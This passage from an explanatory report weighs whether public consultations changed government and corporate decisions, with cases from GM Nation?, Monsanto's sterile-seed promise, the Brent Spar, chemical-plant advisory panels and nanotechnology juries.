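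Malcolm Grant, who chaired the steering board, seems to have believed the government was serious. In the Open University's *GM*, he describes a government "fully committed" to open discussion and to taking account of what it heard. But ministers could keep that promise without changing policy. They had not promised to follow the result, or said how much weight each of the three exercises would carry or what they would do if the public and the scientists disagreed.

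Many participants suspected that this was all the meetings would do. They took place a few months after the invasion of Iraq, which the government had joined despite large protests, and some people asked whether it would ignore their views on crops too. The chair of one meeting tried to steer the discussion back to agriculture, but participants kept returning to the comparison.

#### What the public said and how far to believe it

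The final report, published in September 2003, found that people were generally uneasy about gene-modified crops and that few supported growing them commercially in the near future. It also found widespread mistrust of government and multinational companies. Just over half of those in the open debate opposed growing the crops in Britain under any circumstances.

The Agricultural Biotechnology Council, an industry body, said that campaigners had hijacked the meetings. The independent evaluators, who had behind-the-scenes access and collected data for 12 months, partly agreed. They concluded that the debate had failed to reach people who were not already engaged, and that outright opposition in the population was probably lower than its findings indicated. FoodNavigator's *British opposition to GM over-estimated, claims report* (2004) records that they still considered the debate an innovative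 and important experiment.

The ten recruited groups help show how large the error was. Their members started out less certain than people at the open meetings and saw more possible benefits, especially in medicine. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of the medical benefits but also more worried about the risks. At the end they still did not want early commercial growing, although they favoured delay over a permanent ban. The open meetings therefore probably exaggerated how strongly people objected, but they seem to have correctly shown which way opinion leaned.

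The organisers removed the names of sources from the workbook they gave these groups. People often judge a claim about safety partly by who is making it, but the groups could not tell whether a statement came from a biotechnology company or an environmental charity. The evaluators questioned how meaningful information is without its source.

### Why Britain approved a gene-modified maize in 2004

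FarmingUK's *Margaret Becket responds to GM Nation? report* said that Margaret Beckett, the environment secretary, would "reflect carefully" on the debate together with the science and economic reviews. In March 2004 she approved the commercial growing of Chardon LL, a maize for feeding cattle. The debate, the farm trials and the market could each explain what happened to the crop, but these explanations lead to different predictions.

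The government's decisions are strong evidence that ministers followed the crop trials rather than the public debate. The trials, whose first results came out in October 2003, found more wildlife in fields of genetically modified maize than in conventional maize, but less in fields of genetically modified beet and oilseed rape. Beckett approved the maize and opposed the other two. If ministers had followed the debate, they would have refused or delayed the maize too, since the public had not distinguished between the crops and even the recruited groups wanted a delay.

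Opponents of the approval also attributed it to the farm trials. In *Decision on Commercial Growing of GM Maize*, Novotny (2004) wrote that the trials seemed to be its only basis, and that a separate MORI poll also showed more people opposed to eating GM food than in favour. Novotny considered the maize trials invalid. Critics objected that most of the conventional maize in the trials had been treated with atrazine, a harsh weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw, and that almost any alternative would therefore have looked good for wildlife.

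The timing also worked against the debate. The public meetings ended in July, about three months before the trial results appeared, so participants never discussed the evidence that turned out to matter most. The government could then present the results as new information the public had not considered.

The market explains why farmers never grew the maize commercially in Britain. Bayer, which owned Chardon LL, withdrew it at the end of March, saying that the government's conditions would make it uneconomic. British supermarkets had already removed gene-modified ingredients from their own brands several years earlier, in response to their customers. The government had approved the crop, so its absence from British fields in 2005 doesn't show that the government listened to *GM Nation?*.

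The debate could still have influenced the conditions that Bayer complained about. In its formal response, the government said existing rules could deal with most of the public's concerns but promised further action on a few points, including consumer choice and how modified and conventional crops could "coexist" on neighbouring farms. Goodin and Dryzek count this as a success for the debate. They add that the government had wanted to move policy in favour of the crops and failed, so leaving the rules much as they were was itself a result.

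This second claim is difficult to check. EU law already required regulators to assess each crop separately, whatever British ministers wanted, so we can infer little about the debate's influence from the system staying the same. On coexistence, the government's advisory commission published its own report in November 2003, and organic farmers had been asking for protection for years. The debate may have added to this pressure, but it is hard to say more than that. For the approval itself, the evidence suggests that the debate was not the cause.

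### How companies responded

No company hosted any of these forums, but companies sent speakers to some and read the results. Two firms appear to have changed their plans afterwards.

In 1992 a Danish panel considered genetically modified animals. It deplored the idea of redesigning animals to withstand the conditions on existing farms but accepted genetic engineering that would help treat incurable diseases. According to an account that Goodin and Dryzek quote, Novo Nordisk, a large Danish biotechnology company, then re-evaluated its research strategy and chose to focus on work that the public was more likely to accept, such as using animals to produce drugs for severe illnesses. Representatives of Danish industry said more generally that the conferences helped companies foresee objections and improve products early.

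This would be a more substantial change than most that governments made, since it concerned what the company would develop. But there is little evidence for it. Novo Nordisk was already one of the world's main makers of insulin and had good commercial reasons to prefer medicines to farm animals.

The second company is Monsanto, then the leading seller of genetically modified seeds. In March 1999 a panel of 14 Australians met in Canberra to discuss gene technology in food, at a conference that an advocacy group had initiated. Monsanto's representative treated it as a public relations event and told the panel, in effect, that it needed education and reassurance. The members reacted with such hostility that he gave up his reserved seat on the floor and watched from the balcony as they presented their report. Goodin and Dryzek say that Monsanto realised for the first time that it could lose the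 public argument, and changed its communications strategy.

The panel had asked for caution but not a ban or moratorium, and politicians cited its report in later debates on legislation. There is no sign that Monsanto changed what it sold. The company learned from the conference to speak to the public differently, which could be a first step towards listening to them or simply better marketing.

### Genome editing since 2021

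More recent forums have dealt with genome editing, which alters an organism's DNA at chosen points. In June 2021 the University of Canberra brought together about two dozen Australians for four days to discuss its use in humans. In September 2022 a jury of 21 people with personal experience of inherited conditions met at the Wellcome Genome Campus near Cambridge. A majority voted that the British government should consider changing the law so that doctors could edit embryos to prevent serious genetic disease.

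A university ran the first jury and a research charity's education programme hosted the second, so neither host had any power over the law. In 2025, starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was still illegal in both countries.

Australia did relax a related rule in 2022, when its parliament legalised mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of a donor's egg so that a child does not inherit mitochondrial disease from its mother. But the government had introduced the bill in March 2021, three months before the jury met, and campaigners for affected families had been asking for the change long before that.

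England has changed its law on gene-edited crops and livestock considerably. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempted many gene-edited plants and animals from the rules on genetically modified organisms, and the new system for plants took effect in November 2025. The government had consulted the public in 2021, in writing rather than through a citizens' jury. Most of the individuals who replied wanted to keep gene-edited organisms under the old rules, but ministers followed their scientific advisers, who considered such organisms no riskier than those breeders could produce by conventional methods.

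## Did dialogues run by chemical, oil and food companies change what the companies did?

A company that holds a forum about its own conduct can act on the advice itself, which few hosts of the biotechnology panels could do. From the late 1980s, chemical, oil and food companies held hundreds of such forums in the United States and Britain. Local panels persuaded managers at some chemical plants to change how they handled waste. On larger questions, such as whether to sell genetically modified food or sink a disused oil installation, companies yielded mainly to their customers, and the dialogues had more effect on what the companies did next.

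### Unilever's Contact Group

From 1994 to 2001, Unilever, the Anglo-Dutch maker of food and household goods, held talks with British environmental and consumer groups about genetically modified food. The talks began two years before the first large shipments of modified soya reached Europe. *Institutionalising non-governmental organisation dialogue at Unilever* (Doubleday, 2004) describes a "Contact Group" in which people from the company and the campaign groups discussed the questions that selling modified food would raise, and developed close working relations. This stakeholder dialogue lasted as long as many standing advisory bodies, but Unilever alone decided what went into its products.

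Through the group, Unilever sponsored academic research on public attitudes. The best-known result was *Uncertain world* (1997), a Lancaster University report by Grove-White and others, published in association with Unilever and with help from Green Alliance, an environmental organisation. The researchers held focus groups in 1996, before genetically modified food became controversial in Britain. Participants knew little about genetics but had many opinions about the institutions in charge of it. They repeatedly brought up BSE, and were sceptical and even derisive about official claims of "no scientific evidence of harm", according to the ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999).

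Unilever therefore had two years' warning that reassurances about safety would not work. So did the government, whose chief scientist, Robert May, wrote in a letter in March 1999 that he wished he had read the report earlier. The ESRC programme, which funded work by the Lancaster researchers and had an interest in promoting it, says the report significantly influenced policy debates, especially through the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. May's letter partly supports this, but he wrote it after the public row had begun.

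The study followed from three meetings as well as from Unilever's Contact Group. The Lancaster team had predicted in 1995 that modified food would meet serious public opposition. It then organised the meetings with Green Alliance, bringing together regulators, companies and environmental groups, and found that none of the three had confidence in how Britain regulated modified organisms.

#### Why Unilever dropped modified ingredients

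In 1997 Unilever announced that it would label Batchelors Beanfeast, a soya-based packet meal, as containing genetically modified soya. Hundreds of products sold in Britain had ingredients from modified crops, and almost none were labelled. The Contact Group may have encouraged this step, but campaigners and the government were asking for labels anyway. Four years of dialogue did not prevent a protest over Beanfeast, the one product Unilever had been open about. Schoon (1998), in *Unilever targeted over genetic food*, reported that supporters of Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth protested outside a London supermarket that sold it. A Unilever spokesman complained that the company had done "what everybody was asking us to".

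On 27 April 1999 Unilever's two main British food businesses said they would stop using genetically modified ingredients "for the time being". Marketing Week's *Unilever bows to pressure to axe GM foods* (1999) reported that Beanfeast would lose its modified soya within two months and that some ready meals would follow when other supplies became available. Unilever blamed "growing confusion among consumers" about the ingredients' advantages. FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999) quoted another Unilever statement, which referred to the wishes of "a growing number of consumers in the UK".

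The timing also suggests that customers prompted the change. The Contact Group had met for nearly five years while Unilever continued to use modified soya. The company then reversed its policy within about three months of February 1999, when a national argument about modified food broke out. Tesco made a similar announcement the same day as Unilever, and most of the other big supermarket chains had already acted (Waugh, *Tesco and Unilever ban GM products banned*, 1999). Nestlé's British company followed a day later (ecoglobe, *Food giants turn ge-free*, 1999). Neither Tesco nor Nestlé had taken part in Unilever's dialogue.

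Managers had not changed their minds about the technology either. Gavin Neath, who chaired one of the two Unilever businesses, said the decision did not affect its "long-held belief in the potential of modern biotechnology". The company reserved the right to bring the ingredients back if consumers became more receptive or unmodified soya became scarce.

Studies of the campaign against modified food also point to market conditions. Levidow and Bijman, in *Farm Inputs under Pressure from the European Food Industry*, argue that supermarkets became more vulnerable to consumer concerns as they sold more food under their own names. Shoppers who disliked an ingredient in these products could blame the supermarket, and each chain had reason to fear losing them to a rival. Schurman and Munro, in *Targeting capital*, compare British campaigners, who effectively closed the country's market for modified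 food, with American campaigners, who had a negligible effect in the same years. They attribute the difference partly to how each country's food industry was organised. Schurman, in *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, likewise treats the industry's structure as a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe.

The dialogue could still have made the retreat easier. Managers who had spent years talking with campaigners, and had paid for the Lancaster research, may have been quicker to accept that the objections would last. This is a reasonable guess, but nobody has traced such an effect.

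#### Consumers as citizens

Doubleday finds that the group influenced how Unilever thought about the public. The idea of the "consumer-citizen" emerged from the group's work, and Unilever tried to use it to redefine its relations with consumers. It describes shoppers who can think about a company as citizens do, and may care about who controls farming as well as the price of food. However, the company decides what to do about their concerns, and shoppers who disagree can only complain or buy something else.

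The idea seems to have had limited reach within the company. In a speech in early 2002, Unilever's chairman, Niall FitzGerald, called for a "fresh start" on modified food. Marketing Week's *Son of Frankenstein?* reported him saying that the industry had "badly misjudged the public mood" and had failed to offer people products with real benefits. The focus groups had asked what the crops were for, but also who had decided to develop them and whether regulators could stand up to large companies. FitzGerald's answer was to work with consumers and speak their language. Marketing Week's *Niall produces food for thought* concluded that he saw modified food as a "technical, communications problem".

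Unilever had no plans to sell modified food at the time, despite its chairman's hopes, but it continued to pay for research on trust. In March 2001, Unilever, Green Alliance and the Royal Society of Arts commissioned a survey of 1,002 people. Only 36% believed what the food industry told them about modified food, according to GMWatch's *Public wary of scientists claims*. Unilever later also took part in public discussions of nanotechnology.

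### Monsanto's promise not to sell sterile seeds

Monsanto had more to lose than Unilever, which could buy different soya. In 1998 Monsanto ran an advertising campaign to win over European consumers. By March 1999 its president, Hendrik Verfaillie, had admitted that the campaign had backfired and that activists had outsmarted the company. FWi's *Monsanto admits GM promotion failed* (1999) also reported that Monsanto planned to appoint an outside advisory council of scientists and environmentalists.

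Campaigners were especially angry about sterile-seed technology, which they called "Terminator" and which nobody was yet selling. It would alter a crop so that the seed it produced would not grow. Farmers who planted the crop would have to buy new seed every year instead of saving some from each harvest, as many in poor countries do. The main patent belonged to the US Department of Agriculture and Delta and Pine Land, a cotton seed company that Monsanto was trying to buy.

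In the summer of 1999 Gordon Conway, an ecologist and president of the Rockefeller Foundation, spoke to Monsanto's board. The foundation had spent heavily on plant biotechnology for developing countries, so the directors could not easily dismiss him as an opponent of the science. Conway's requests included giving up sterile seeds and accepting the labelling of modified food. Within hours the foundation published its requests as seven challenges. Monsanto was furious, according to a Guardian article republished by IATP, an American farm policy institute, but the company's public statement called the meeting "frank and productive".

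On 4 October 1999 Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, promised in an open letter to Conway not to commercialise sterile-seed technology. He said the promise was based on input from Conway and "a wide range of other experts and stakeholders", including farmers (Shapiro, 1999, *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*).

#### Conway, the campaigners or the market?

Shapiro's letter is weak evidence of Conway's influence. A company under attack would rather give way to a respected foundation than to protesters, and would credit the foundation no matter who had persuaded it. ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) attributed the decision to 18 months of controversy and worldwide popular opposition. The group had coined the nickname "Terminator" for the technology, so it had its own reasons to credit campaigning.

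Monsanto's investors and customers were worried too. The Nation's *The Politics of Food* quoted a forecast for investors that modified crops would become a "pariah", and reported a sharp fall in Monsanto's share price. Down To Earth's *Going slow on terminators* (1999) reported that some experts thought Monsanto feared American farmers would go back to unmodified seed.

Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, concludes that Monsanto appears to have changed course "above all" because of Conway's rebuke. Graham also considers other pressures on the company. The technology's commercial value was uncertain, Monsanto's image and share price were suffering, and hardly anyone supported sterile seeds.

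The three explanations are compatible. The campaigners made sterile seeds notorious, and without them Conway might never have raised the subject. Monsanto's falling share price gave it a reason to make some concession in 1999, but does not explain why it chose this one. Conway had asked for this concession directly, in front of the people who could grant it, a few months before Monsanto made it. The meeting therefore probably had some influence on the promise, though the evidence does not show what part it played in the company's own deliberations.

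The promise also cost Monsanto only possible future income and no existing sales, because Shapiro described the technologies as "still in the conceptual or developmental stage". Labelling would have affected products already in the shops, and Monsanto continued to oppose compulsory labels in the United States for years.

#### Did the promise hold?

Monsanto never sold sterile seeds, but its 1999 promise did not cover related methods that would switch off a valuable trait while leaving the seed fertile. ETC Group complained at once that work on these methods was continuing. In 2003 a Monsanto employee helped write a seed industry paper in favour of sterile-seed technology, which alarmed campaigners quoted in GMWatch's *Monsanto promotes terminator seed technology*. A few years later the company described its promise as applying to food crops, which was narrower than the original, and said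 it did not rule out using such technology in the future.

Governments had also acted by then. In 2000 the countries in the UN Convention on Biological Diversity recommended against approving sterile-seed technology for field tests until scientists had studied it further, and they reaffirmed this in 2006. Monsanto's promise may have kept the seeds off the market at first, but later they would have been hard to sell in much of the world even without it.

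### Monsanto's consultations and its 2000 pledge

In September 1999, shortly before the promise, Monsanto asked the Environment Council, a British charity that specialised in dialogues between opponents, to arrange four meetings with environmental and consumer groups. Lean (1999) reported in the Independent that the British government then agreed to join. The Council compared the plan to a peace process. It wanted the opposing sides to define the problem together, agree on a solution and carry it out, so that the government would no longer announce a decision and then defend it. It hoped to hold a large meeting the following spring, after a month of exploratory talks.

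The remit was therefore unusually wide, but the groups had not yet agreed to negotiate, and many distrusted Monsanto's motives. In the same month as the promise, Shapiro told a Greenpeace conference by video link that the company's enthusiasm could have come across as arrogance. Kingsnorth (1999), in *Bob's Box of Tricks*, called sounding contrite "Monsanto's newest public relations ploy".

In *Sleeping with the Enemy?*, Burchell and Cook drew on interviews, workshops and focus groups with British companies, campaign groups and facilitators. They argue that most companies entered into dialogue because they "found themselves with little option". Campaigners worried that regular meetings would make them less independent and weaken their demands.

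Late in 2000 Monsanto, by then under Verfaillie, issued a pledge with five headings: dialogue, transparency, respect, sharing and benefits (GMWatch, *New Monsanto and GMO propaganda*). The company promised to publish its safety data or summaries of it, to help poor farmers, and to work within the law (GMWatch, *Guardian on contrite Monsanto*, 2000). Outsiders could check the promise to publish data much more easily than the pledge of respect.

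Monsanto broke the promise about the law within two years. In 2002 one of its managers arranged a $50,000 bribe to an Indonesian official to try to avoid an environmental study of its genetically modified cotton. The company admitted this and in 2005 agreed to pay $1.5 million in penalties to the American authorities. One manager's crime doesn't prove that the whole pledge was insincere, but it shows that a general promise of good behaviour guaranteed little.

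Buyers had a more visible effect than dialogues on what Monsanto sold. The company gave up modified potatoes in 2001 and stopped developing modified wheat for the market in 2004, and it did not need a dialogue to learn that customers would not order them. FoodAnthro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*, a review of a book by Schurman and Munro, explains that food processors, retailers, restaurants and eventually farmers were afraid to buy these crops.

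### The Brent Spar

The effects of outside pressure and dialogue are easier to separate in Shell's dispute over the Brent Spar buoy, because the dialogue came after the pressure. Shell stopped using the buoy in 1991, studied the alternatives and decided that sinking it in the deep Atlantic would be cheaper and safer for workers than breaking it up on land. The British government approved the plan. Shell had consulted officials and some other interested parties, but it had not held a forum where critics could argue for another outcome.

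Greenpeace occupied the Brent Spar at the end of April 1995. During the boycott that followed, someone fired shots at a Shell petrol station, and the German chancellor complained to the British prime minister. On 20 June Shell abandoned its plan to sink the Brent Spar, which was already being towed to the site. The company still said that its original choice was sound, and the British government was furious. Greenpeace later apologised for greatly overestimating how much oil was left on board. Losing a technical argument was clearly not the reason Shell changed its plan.

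Shell invited outsiders to help choose an alternative only after it had dropped the plan to sink the structure. It asked engineering firms for proposals and paid a charity, the Environment Council, to run the dialogue. Environmentalists, engineers, academics and others met at seminars in several European cities in 1996 and 1997 to discuss the shortlisted proposals and the criteria for choosing between them, such as energy use, safety, pollution and cost. Sinking formally remained an option, as a benchmark, because the British government wanted any alternative to be at least as good, but Shell was very unlikely to return to it after the boycott.

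In January 1998 Shell chose to cut the hull into rings and use them as the base of a new quay near Stavanger in Norway. Contractors finished the work in 1999. The dialogue gave participants a chance to argue for reusing material and reducing waste before Shell chose, and those who did could accept the quay. However, the engineers had proposed it, a Norwegian port had a use for it, and Shell made the final choice, also considering cost and safety. The decision matched what many participants wanted, but outsiders cannot tell whether Shell would have chosen differently after the same engineering competition without the seminars.

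The boycott had already forced Shell to abandon its plan to sink the Brent Spar, so the dialogue could influence only how Shell disposed of it instead. That choice still affected workers, pollution and cost, and it probably benefited from calmer discussion than was possible in June 1995. But a company that cites such a forum as proof that it listens should not count the abandoned sinking among the forum's results.

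### Advisory panels at chemical plants

American chemical companies held far more forums than Unilever, Monsanto or Shell, and gave them more modest tasks. The Bhopal disaster of 1984 had badly damaged the industry's reputation. *Community Advisory Panels* (Burton, 1999) reports that Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, suggested to a Dow Chemical executive that the industry find ways to rebuild trust. Canadian companies had already adopted a Responsible Care code in 1985, and the heads of Dow and Union Carbide encouraged American firms to do the same. Only two plants had community panels when work on the American code began. *Community advisory panels within the chemical industry* (Lynn and Chess, 1994) counted more than 200, and five years later Burton put the number at about 375.

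#### Sandman's case for sharing control

In a 1990 talk to the industry, Sandman distinguished the "hazard" of a chemical plant, such as its expected deaths per year, from people's "outrage" about it. Outrage depends on things like fairness, trust and who has control. Sandman argued that neighbours who are angry about how a company treats them will not listen to figures showing that the hazard is small, and that much of their anger was justified. Sandman therefore advised companies to let outsiders check their claims and help shape their plans. The talk suggested the slogan "We want you to track us, not trust us", and compared an independent environmental audit to an ordinary financial one.

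On this view, even an inconvenient panel is good for the company, because people who have had some control are less likely to try to shut the plant down. Sandman insisted that companies should invite sceptics as well as friendly neighbours, and that their involvement "must entail real impact, not just cooptation".

Critics think the theory helps companies too much, by winning over or outnumbering their opponents on panels. Burton, writing in a magazine that monitors the public relations industry, quotes Sandman's description of what he calls outrage reduction, in which former troublemakers join a panel, learn about the company's problems and end up "sounding a lot like industry apologists". Ben Woodhouse, the Dow executive, recommended first choosing three or four members with moderate views, who would then keep the more radical members in line. Stephen Lester, science director of an American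 environmental health group, told Burton that panels could leave one or two community members "overwhelmed, out-voiced and out-voted".

Both sides agree that members often become more sympathetic to the company. That could be because they have learned something true about the plant, or because they find it awkward to criticise people they have dinner with every month. Members' opinions alone can't show which explanation is right, so it helps to look at what the plants did.

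#### What changed at the plants

Lynn and Chess reviewed the early evidence and found that the panels' goals, membership and impact varied. They warned that panels might become "vehicles of persuasion" and change nothing about health or safety. Chess and colleagues published detailed studies of individual plants through Rutgers University between 1991 and 1995, two of them with Lynn. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adapted four of these studies for a guide to public involvement, EPA's *Appendix 1*, and added a fifth panel from its own interviews in 1998. The agency was promoting this kind of engagement and picked cases that offered lessons, so these five panels are not a fair sample of the hundreds that existed.

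| Plant | Who sat on the panel | Changes the panel contributed to | Other pressure on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rohm and Haas, Pennsylvania (from 1986) | Mayor, local officials and civic groups | Advertisements explaining a planned incinerator; early warning to police about incidents | A public dispute over a waste landfill |
| Vulcan, Kansas (from 1988) | About a dozen active members, including scientists, neighbours and the Sierra Club | End of deep-well waste disposal; extra pollution control equipment | Protests and a place on a national list of top polluters |
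| Sybron, New Jersey (from 1989) | Neighbours within 1.5 miles; no activist groups | Repairs to a ballpark and an old schoolhouse | A chemical leak, a fire and state investigators |
| Shell, California (from 1990) | 12 members, including managers, retired staff and two environmentalists | Earlier public meetings; removal of asphalt spread near homes | An oil spill in 1988 and the need for a building permit |
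| Lucent, Pennsylvania (from 1996) | 20 members, including environmental activists and union representatives | Lower use of water and treatment chemicals | An EPA offer of more flexible regulation |

Vulcan made the most substantial change. It had planned a hazardous waste incinerator at its Wichita plant, and its public meetings had turned into shouting matches. Environmentalists were also considering a dialogue, and one group recommended a facilitator, who helped Vulcan set up a panel. Vulcan dropped the incinerator soon afterwards. The panel may have contributed, but the company said the main reason was cost, so the decision is weak evidence that the panel influenced Vulcan.

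Vulcan's decision about the plant's waste wells is much better evidence. The company pumped hazardous waste deep underground, and had concluded from its own assessment that this was safe. It agreed to pay for an independent consultant, chosen by the panel, to examine that assessment. The panel eventually persuaded Vulcan to phase out the wells and build a plant that turned the waste into a product it could sell. This decision concerned how the plant operated, and the researchers directly credit the panel with it. The EPA's summary does not explain how they ruled out other causes, such as tighter rules on waste wells or the income from selling the product, so the claim counts as traced but still needs independent confirmation.

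Vulcan's panel had two advantages. Some members had scientific training and could question the company's data, and the panel could call on an expert who did not work for Vulcan. But the presence of technical members made people with less expertise more hesitant to speak. It was also unclear whether the panel represented the community. The panel, its meetings and the studies cost the company about $20,000 to $30,000 a year.

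Sybron's panel had far less effect. Sybron invited only people who lived near its New Jersey plant, and hoped they would act as a buffer against environmental groups. Managers were surprised by how few questions the members asked about emissions, and one thought they did not know enough to probe further. By its own estimate, Sybron spent more than $1 million on environmental improvements and community relations, and the programme won an award from the Public Relations Society of America. The company's safety and odour control improved, but it had just had a chemical leak, a serious fire and a visit from state investigators, and the researchers could not say how much the panel had influenced its operations.

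At its refinery in Martinez, California, Shell even used the advisory panel to argue against outside scrutiny. An environmental group had proposed that the county create a "community inspector". Panel members at one meeting agreed to oppose the proposal, and Shell cited their agreement at a public hearing. Members who had missed the meeting were angry, and one who had attended said she had changed her mind. The panel decided to stop taking formal positions. Its members had learned how easily a company can use an advisory panel's name, but giving up formal recommendations also made it harder for anyone to check whether Shell followed their advice.

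It is also unclear whether the panels made companies more popular. Rohm and Haas surveyed local people in 1985, 1988 and 1990 but could not tell whether its efforts had improved their opinion of the plant. Trust in the chemical industry was falling at the time, so opinion might have been worse without the panel.

#### When the company needed a signature

In 1996 the chip maker Intel held negotiations in Chandler, Arizona, to get the EPA's permission to change its manufacturing processes without applying for a new permit each time. The EPA required an agreement with local stakeholders, and in this case community members had to consent as well as regulators. The negotiating group had 15 members, several of them from Intel's existing advisory panel, and met for 11 months. Intel got a single limit on the site's air pollution in place of many separate ones. In return it agreed to recycle more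 water and leave a wider gap between the factory and nearby homes, the things residents cared about most.

Intel had to offer something to get its permit. But the residents were unpaid and had less expertise than the company, and most participants said they had felt pressure to drop objections. National environmental groups published a letter against the agreement on the day the members signed it, arguing that Intel had got too much.

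#### The industry's national panel

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, also had a national panel from 1989 to 2001. About 15 unpaid members sat on it at a time, including environmentalists, academics and community organisers, and it met on 49 weekends. The panel influenced the timing of at least one decision. The industry had intended to keep quiet about its Responsible Care programme until it had results to show. Sandman reports that the panel strongly advised against waiting, and the association advertised the programme nationally in April 1990.

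In its farewell message, the American Chemistry Council Public Advisory Panel (2001) claimed a larger success, saying it had convinced the industry that outsiders should help check whether companies followed the code. This is the panel's own account, but its members had little reason to flatter the Council, which had just disbanded them. They complained that in recent years the Council had given them selected information and made little use of their advice. They also said it had not responded properly to climate change or accepted unions as partners at the national level, and that its lobbying was "too often" at odds with Responsible Care.

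When critics said the industry's opposition to the Clean Air Act of 1990 proved that it did not live up to its promises, Woodhouse replied that trying to do the right thing did not mean "we have to be stupid". A panel in Wichita could help to close a waste well, but Washington set the rules for every plant in the country, and the industry did not let its advisers decide its position there.

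## Did early public engagement on nanotechnology reach companies and funders?

The advisory panels at chemical plants dealt mostly with factories already running, and Britain held *GM Nation?* when the crops were almost ready to plant. When nanotechnology became a public issue in the early 2000s, governments, research funders and a few companies tried to consult people much earlier. In 2008 a British research council responded to lay people's objections by leaving automatic medical implants out of a £15 million programme. Most other lay panels had no particular decision to influence. DuPont adopted a safety procedure it had written with an environmental group, but nobody has shown that a lay panel changed what a company developed.

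### Asking people "upstream"

Nanotechnology means making or controlling things about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) in size. A substance can behave differently in particles this small, which may make it more useful but also makes safety tests on larger particles a poor guide. In 2002 ETC Group, the campaigners who had named the "Terminator" seed, called for a moratorium on manufactured nanoparticles. The Prince of Wales joined the debate in 2003, and the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate.

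In *See-through Science*, a pamphlet for the think tank Demos, Wilsdon and Willis (2004) proposed moving public discussion "upstream", to the early stages of research. They argued that people want to know who owns a new technology, who benefits from it and what it is for, as well as whether it is safe. Those questions are hard to reopen once a company has built a factory. In *Moving engagement upstream*, Rogers-Hayden and Pidgeon (2007) warned that late consultation may serve "only token purposes", whatever the host intends, because commercial commitments have already settled the main choices.

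In their 2004 report, the two academies endorsed early debate on nanotechnology because they thought its direction was still open, its social effects were uncertain and most people had not made up their minds. The government agreed. However, according to *Democratic technologies?* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), its reply also called public dialogue "crucial in securing a future for nanotechnologies". A government with that aim may be open to discussing how to develop a technology, but probably not whether to develop it.

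When consultation happens early, there may be no decision for a forum to change. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related dilemma: while a technology is still easy to steer, nobody knows what its effects will be, and by the time they are clear, it is hard to change. In early research, hundreds of laboratories, funders and companies each make small choices, and no one is in charge of the result. An organiser of one British project told Gavelin and colleagues that the scientists and lay people involved had agreed that nobody was taking responsibility for nanotechnology. The organiser said this raised the question "of what you are trying to engage with".

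### Lay panels in Britain and the United States

NanoJury UK, a citizens' jury of 16 people from the Halifax area of West Yorkshire, met in the summer of 2005. Its sponsors included Greenpeace and a Cambridge University nanoscience centre, and the Guardian newspaper was a partner. The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime, a subject they had chosen themselves. They then spent ten sessions on nanotechnology and questioned six witnesses chosen by a panel drawn from several interest groups. The project cost £45,000 in cash, plus a lot of unpaid staff time.

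The jurors unanimously asked for plain-English labels on all manufactured nanoparticles, and for safety tests that treated each one as a new substance. They wanted public money to go to long-term problems such as health and the environment, and they wanted more openness about where it went. They also wanted a committee that included ordinary citizens to decide when future juries should meet. A representative of the government's coordinating group on nanotechnology came to the launch in September 2005 and promised a formal response. Nearly two years later, Gavelin and colleagues reported that the group had not delivered it.

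This was despite sound procedure. *Nanojury UK*, a post on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, reports that the independent evaluator, Nick Pidgeon, praised the representative jury, the oversight panel and even the "direct link into government". Doug Parr of Greenpeace had hoped that a credible jury would achieve more than "endless Greenpeace policy papers", but he felt that the recommendations did not reflect how rich the discussions had been. *The UK Nanojury as 'upstream' public engagement* attributes this to the subject, which the funders had chosen and which had little connection with the jurors' everyday lives.

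#### The Nanodialogues

Between 2005 and 2007, Demos and Lancaster University ran the Nanodialogues, four "experiments" that cost £210,000 in total. They tried to avoid the jury's difficulty by finding each experiment a partner that might use the results.

In the first, 13 residents of east London discussed whether to use nanoparticles to clean up contaminated land. They recommended waiting until scientists knew more about the long-term effects. The partner, the Environment Agency, gave the only formal response that any of the British projects had received by mid-2007. But the Royal Society had advised in 2004 against releasing manufactured nanoparticles into the environment until more was known about them. If British regulators were cautious about such clean-ups, they already had a reason to be before the panel met. The Environment Agency's *A people's inquiry on nanotechnology* also describes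 the whole project as a test of whether upstream engagement was useful, which is a different purpose from making a decision about land.

Two research councils were partners in the second experiment, which asked how the public should be involved in the councils' decisions. Only four lay participants attended the last session and wrote the recommendations, mainly as a summary of the discussion. Participedia lists a joint response from the two councils. One of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), later commissioned the 2008 dialogue on healthcare, so the experiment may have helped it prepare. In the third experiment, the charity Practical Action held a three-day workshop on clean water in Zimbabwe, where participants asked for more local research and for consultation before anyone developed a product.

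Unilever, whose earlier Contact Group had discussed gene-modified food, was the partner in the fourth exercise. In autumn 2006 its research staff helped Demos write scenarios about nanotechnology in hair products, toothpaste and other oral care, and food. Four focus groups in Newcastle and London then discussed the scenarios, and the organisers reported the findings to the company in 2007. Demos' *Nanodialogues* presents this as public discussion of corporate innovation, and the exercise was one of the few early ones with direct access to people who design consumer goods. It also looked a lot like ordinary market research. The groups did not write recommendations that outsiders could compare with Unilever's later products, and the company had not promised to respond in public, so nobody outside it would know if a Unilever scientist dropped an idea because of the discussions.

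#### Why so little followed

Gavelin and colleagues studied six British projects, including these two, and found little evidence that decision-makers used the results. The researchers worked for a group whose members included several of the projects' organisers, so they had no obvious reason to understate the effects.

Part of the trouble was that the projects often advised the wrong body. The government's science office was their main funder, but many of their recommendations were for the environment ministry, Defra, which regulated nanomaterials and had seldom helped to plan the discussions. Some officials had expected a measurement of public opinion and did not know what to do with broad advice from a dozen people. The projects also produced similar advice whatever their method, and it was general enough that a minister could agree with it without changing anything. Participants liked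 the medical and environmental uses, worried about whether anyone could manage the risks, and wanted more openness.

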